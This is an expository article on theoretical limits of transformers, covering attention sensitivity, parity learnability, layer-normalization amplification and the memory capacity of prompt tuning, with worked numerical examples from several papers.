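Hahn's result seems to contradict the √n growth of attention's Lipschitz constant. One difference is that Hahn's result concerns a single output position, while the √n bound combines all of them. This difference alone doesn't explain the growth, because if each of n outputs changes by C/n, the Euclidean length of the combined change is C/√n, which still shrinks as n grows.

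The other difference is sequence length. In the earlier example with one token at 10 and the rest at 5, the token at 10 gets most of the attention until n approaches e²⁵, or about 70 billion. With 7 trillion tokens, it would get about 1%, and its share would then fall roughly as 1/n. The √n growth therefore applies to sequences short enough for one token to get most of the attention, while Hahn's limit applies to much longer ones.

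In trained models, Hahn's limit may begin to matter only at lengths far beyond any real text. The limit allows a single token to have all the attention until the input length n exceeds e^(2B). For BERT and GPT-2, B must be at least about 100, so this length is at least about e²⁰⁰.

Hahn also considers hard attention, in which each position attends only to the token with the highest score. One token can then determine an output however long the input is. But for strings of zeros and ones, Hahn proves that fixing a small fraction of the symbols can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others, regardless of the string's length. This happens because the fixed symbols receive the attention that would otherwise go to the rest.

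### Correct answers with tiny margins

If one symbol can barely change the output, transformers might seem unable to solve tasks in which every symbol matters. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Hahn points out that evaluating nested negations requires the same computation.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a softmax transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. Its first attention layer averages over the whole string to find the fraction of 1s, k/n. A feed-forward layer then marks position k, and two attention heads determine whether k is odd or even, one by favouring odd positions and the other by favouring even ones.

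The model always answers correctly but by a tiny margin, so Hahn's result limits its confidence but not its accuracy. For even n, the final score has magnitude 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is an adjustable constant, and is positive for odd k and negative for even k. With c = 1 and n = 100, the model gives the right answer a probability of only 50.004%.

Layer normalization can restore the model's confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that turns the final vector into (s, −s, 0, …, 0), where s is the tiny score. If ε = 0, normalization turns that vector into (√(d/2), −√(d/2), 0, …, 0) for every positive s, however small, and reverses the signs for negative s. Multiplying the first entry by a large enough number then makes the model as confident as desired.

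This relies on the jump that normalization makes at constant tokens when ε = 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, normalization can amplify a score at most about 316-fold. Chiang and Cholak's experiments fit this: a positive ε reduced the error of their constructed models, but the error still grew with input length, whereas with ε = 0 it didn't depend on length.

They also studied a simpler task, deciding whether a string starts with 1. Transformers trained on short strings often failed on longer ones, because the first token's share of attention shrank. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the sequence length, solved this. If the first token's score is log n and all the others are zero, its exponentiated score is n and the others sum to n − 1, so it keeps about half the attention at any length. The same scaling improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training. It also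 makes the score matrix grow with n, so the bounds for a fixed score matrix no longer imply a ceiling for very long sequences.

### The cost of sensitivity

Chiang and Cholak also found that transformers fail to learn parity in practice, even though some weights would compute it. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how much normalization must amplify small differences.

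The argument starts from a lemma adapted from Hahn and Rofin (2024). For each input string, β is the product over all layers of the largest value of 1 + 1/σ among the tokens, where σ is the number that normalization divides by. If flipping one bit changes the final output by a fixed amount, then β for the original string times β for the altered one must be at least proportional to the string's length N. Parity needs this amplification for every string and every bit, because flipping any bit changes the parity.

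If β is the same for both strings, it must therefore grow at least like √N. Ignoring constants, a one-layer model needs an amplification of 100 for strings of 10,000 bits. A 12-layer model can spread this amplification across its layers, with a factor of only about 1.5 in each, so at ordinary lengths this requirement alone doesn't force any layer of a deep model to amplify much.

When ε is positive, β has a fixed upper limit. Kövér and colleagues conclude that for long enough strings, a given transformer can't compute any non-constant yes-or-no function with a fixed margin. But for 12 layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the product of the two β values can reach 10⁶⁰, so their bound would allow large changes until the string length N is at least around 10⁶⁰.

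With ε = 0, there is no such limit, but large amplification requires a token to have almost equal coordinates just before normalization. Random weights rarely produce such a token when the dimension is large. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights, width D and L layers has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings on which no single flip changes the answer, once N is large enough. For D = 768 and L = 12, this lower bound is about N²⁷.

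Neither parity nor the task of reading the first bit has such strings, so the weights that compute either function with a fixed margin at all lengths have zero volume among all possible weights. The theorem doesn't exclude majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the counts are nearly equal.

In experiments, trained transformers learned majority and the first-bit task at moderate lengths but failed on parity. The first-bit result shows that the theorem has little bearing on ordinary lengths. Kövér and colleagues' proof concerns random weights, although they call these functions provably unlearnable. To extend the proof to training, they rely on other work linking the volume of suitable weights to how well trained networks generalize.

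### What can a tuned prompt store?

Lipschitz bounds can also limit how many different functions a model can compute. Kövér and colleagues show that, for ε > 0, a transformer's output is Lipschitz in its weights, with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. If two sets of weights give opposite answers to some string, each with a fixed margin, they must therefore be at least a certain distance apart. A bounded region can hold only finitely many sets of weights that are all this far from each other, so the number of functions the model can compute with that margin, using weights in the region, has a limit that doesn't grow with string length.

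In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) apply the same counting argument to prompts. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Meyer and colleagues ask how many arbitrary input-output pairs such a prompt can make the model reproduce within an error of ε (unrelated to the constant ε in normalization).

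Nearby prompts give nearly the same outputs, because the transformer is L-Lipschitz. A finite grid of prompts therefore represents all of them, and its size limits how many clearly different sets of outputs are possible. For a prompt of p vectors and k outputs of m tokens each, the share of possible outputs that any prompt can reach becomes vanishingly small once

mk > p × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/(3ε)),

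where r is the largest allowed vector length. The argument requires r > 3ε, and the model omits layer normalization. It covers both masked and unmasked attention.

With r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 100, the limit is about four output tokens per prompt vector. Because L appears inside a logarithm, even a very loose bound on it gives a usable limit. With L = 10²⁶⁴, which was useless for certifying robustness, the limit rises only to 266 output tokens per prompt vector.

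Meyer and colleagues also prove that some limit exists no matter how long the prompt is. They present this as a formal explanation of why language models get worse with long contexts, but the limit is too large to support that interpretation. Its formula contains L to the power of the vector dimension d, so with the same r, ε and L, and d = 768, it exceeds 10²⁹⁰⁰ pairs, far more than any prompt could contain. The theorem also measures error over the outputs for the prompt and the question together, so when the prompt is long, the answer contributes very little to the error.

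Both theorems limit how many arbitrary outputs one prompt can produce on demand. They don't protect a model from harmful prompts, because an attacker may need only one output that the model can already produce.

### Measurements on larger models

The sensitivity measurements in earlier sections cover attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, residual blocks in LLaMA2-7B and the softmax in Qwen3-8B. None of these experiments used adversarial prompts, so they don't show whether a model with smaller local Lipschitz constants resists such prompts better. Adding random noise to the embeddings wouldn't answer this either, because the noisy vectors generally don't correspond to any text. A direct test would compare models of similar ability, measure how much their scores change when tokens are replaced or added, and check whether the less sensitive models also resist more attacks.
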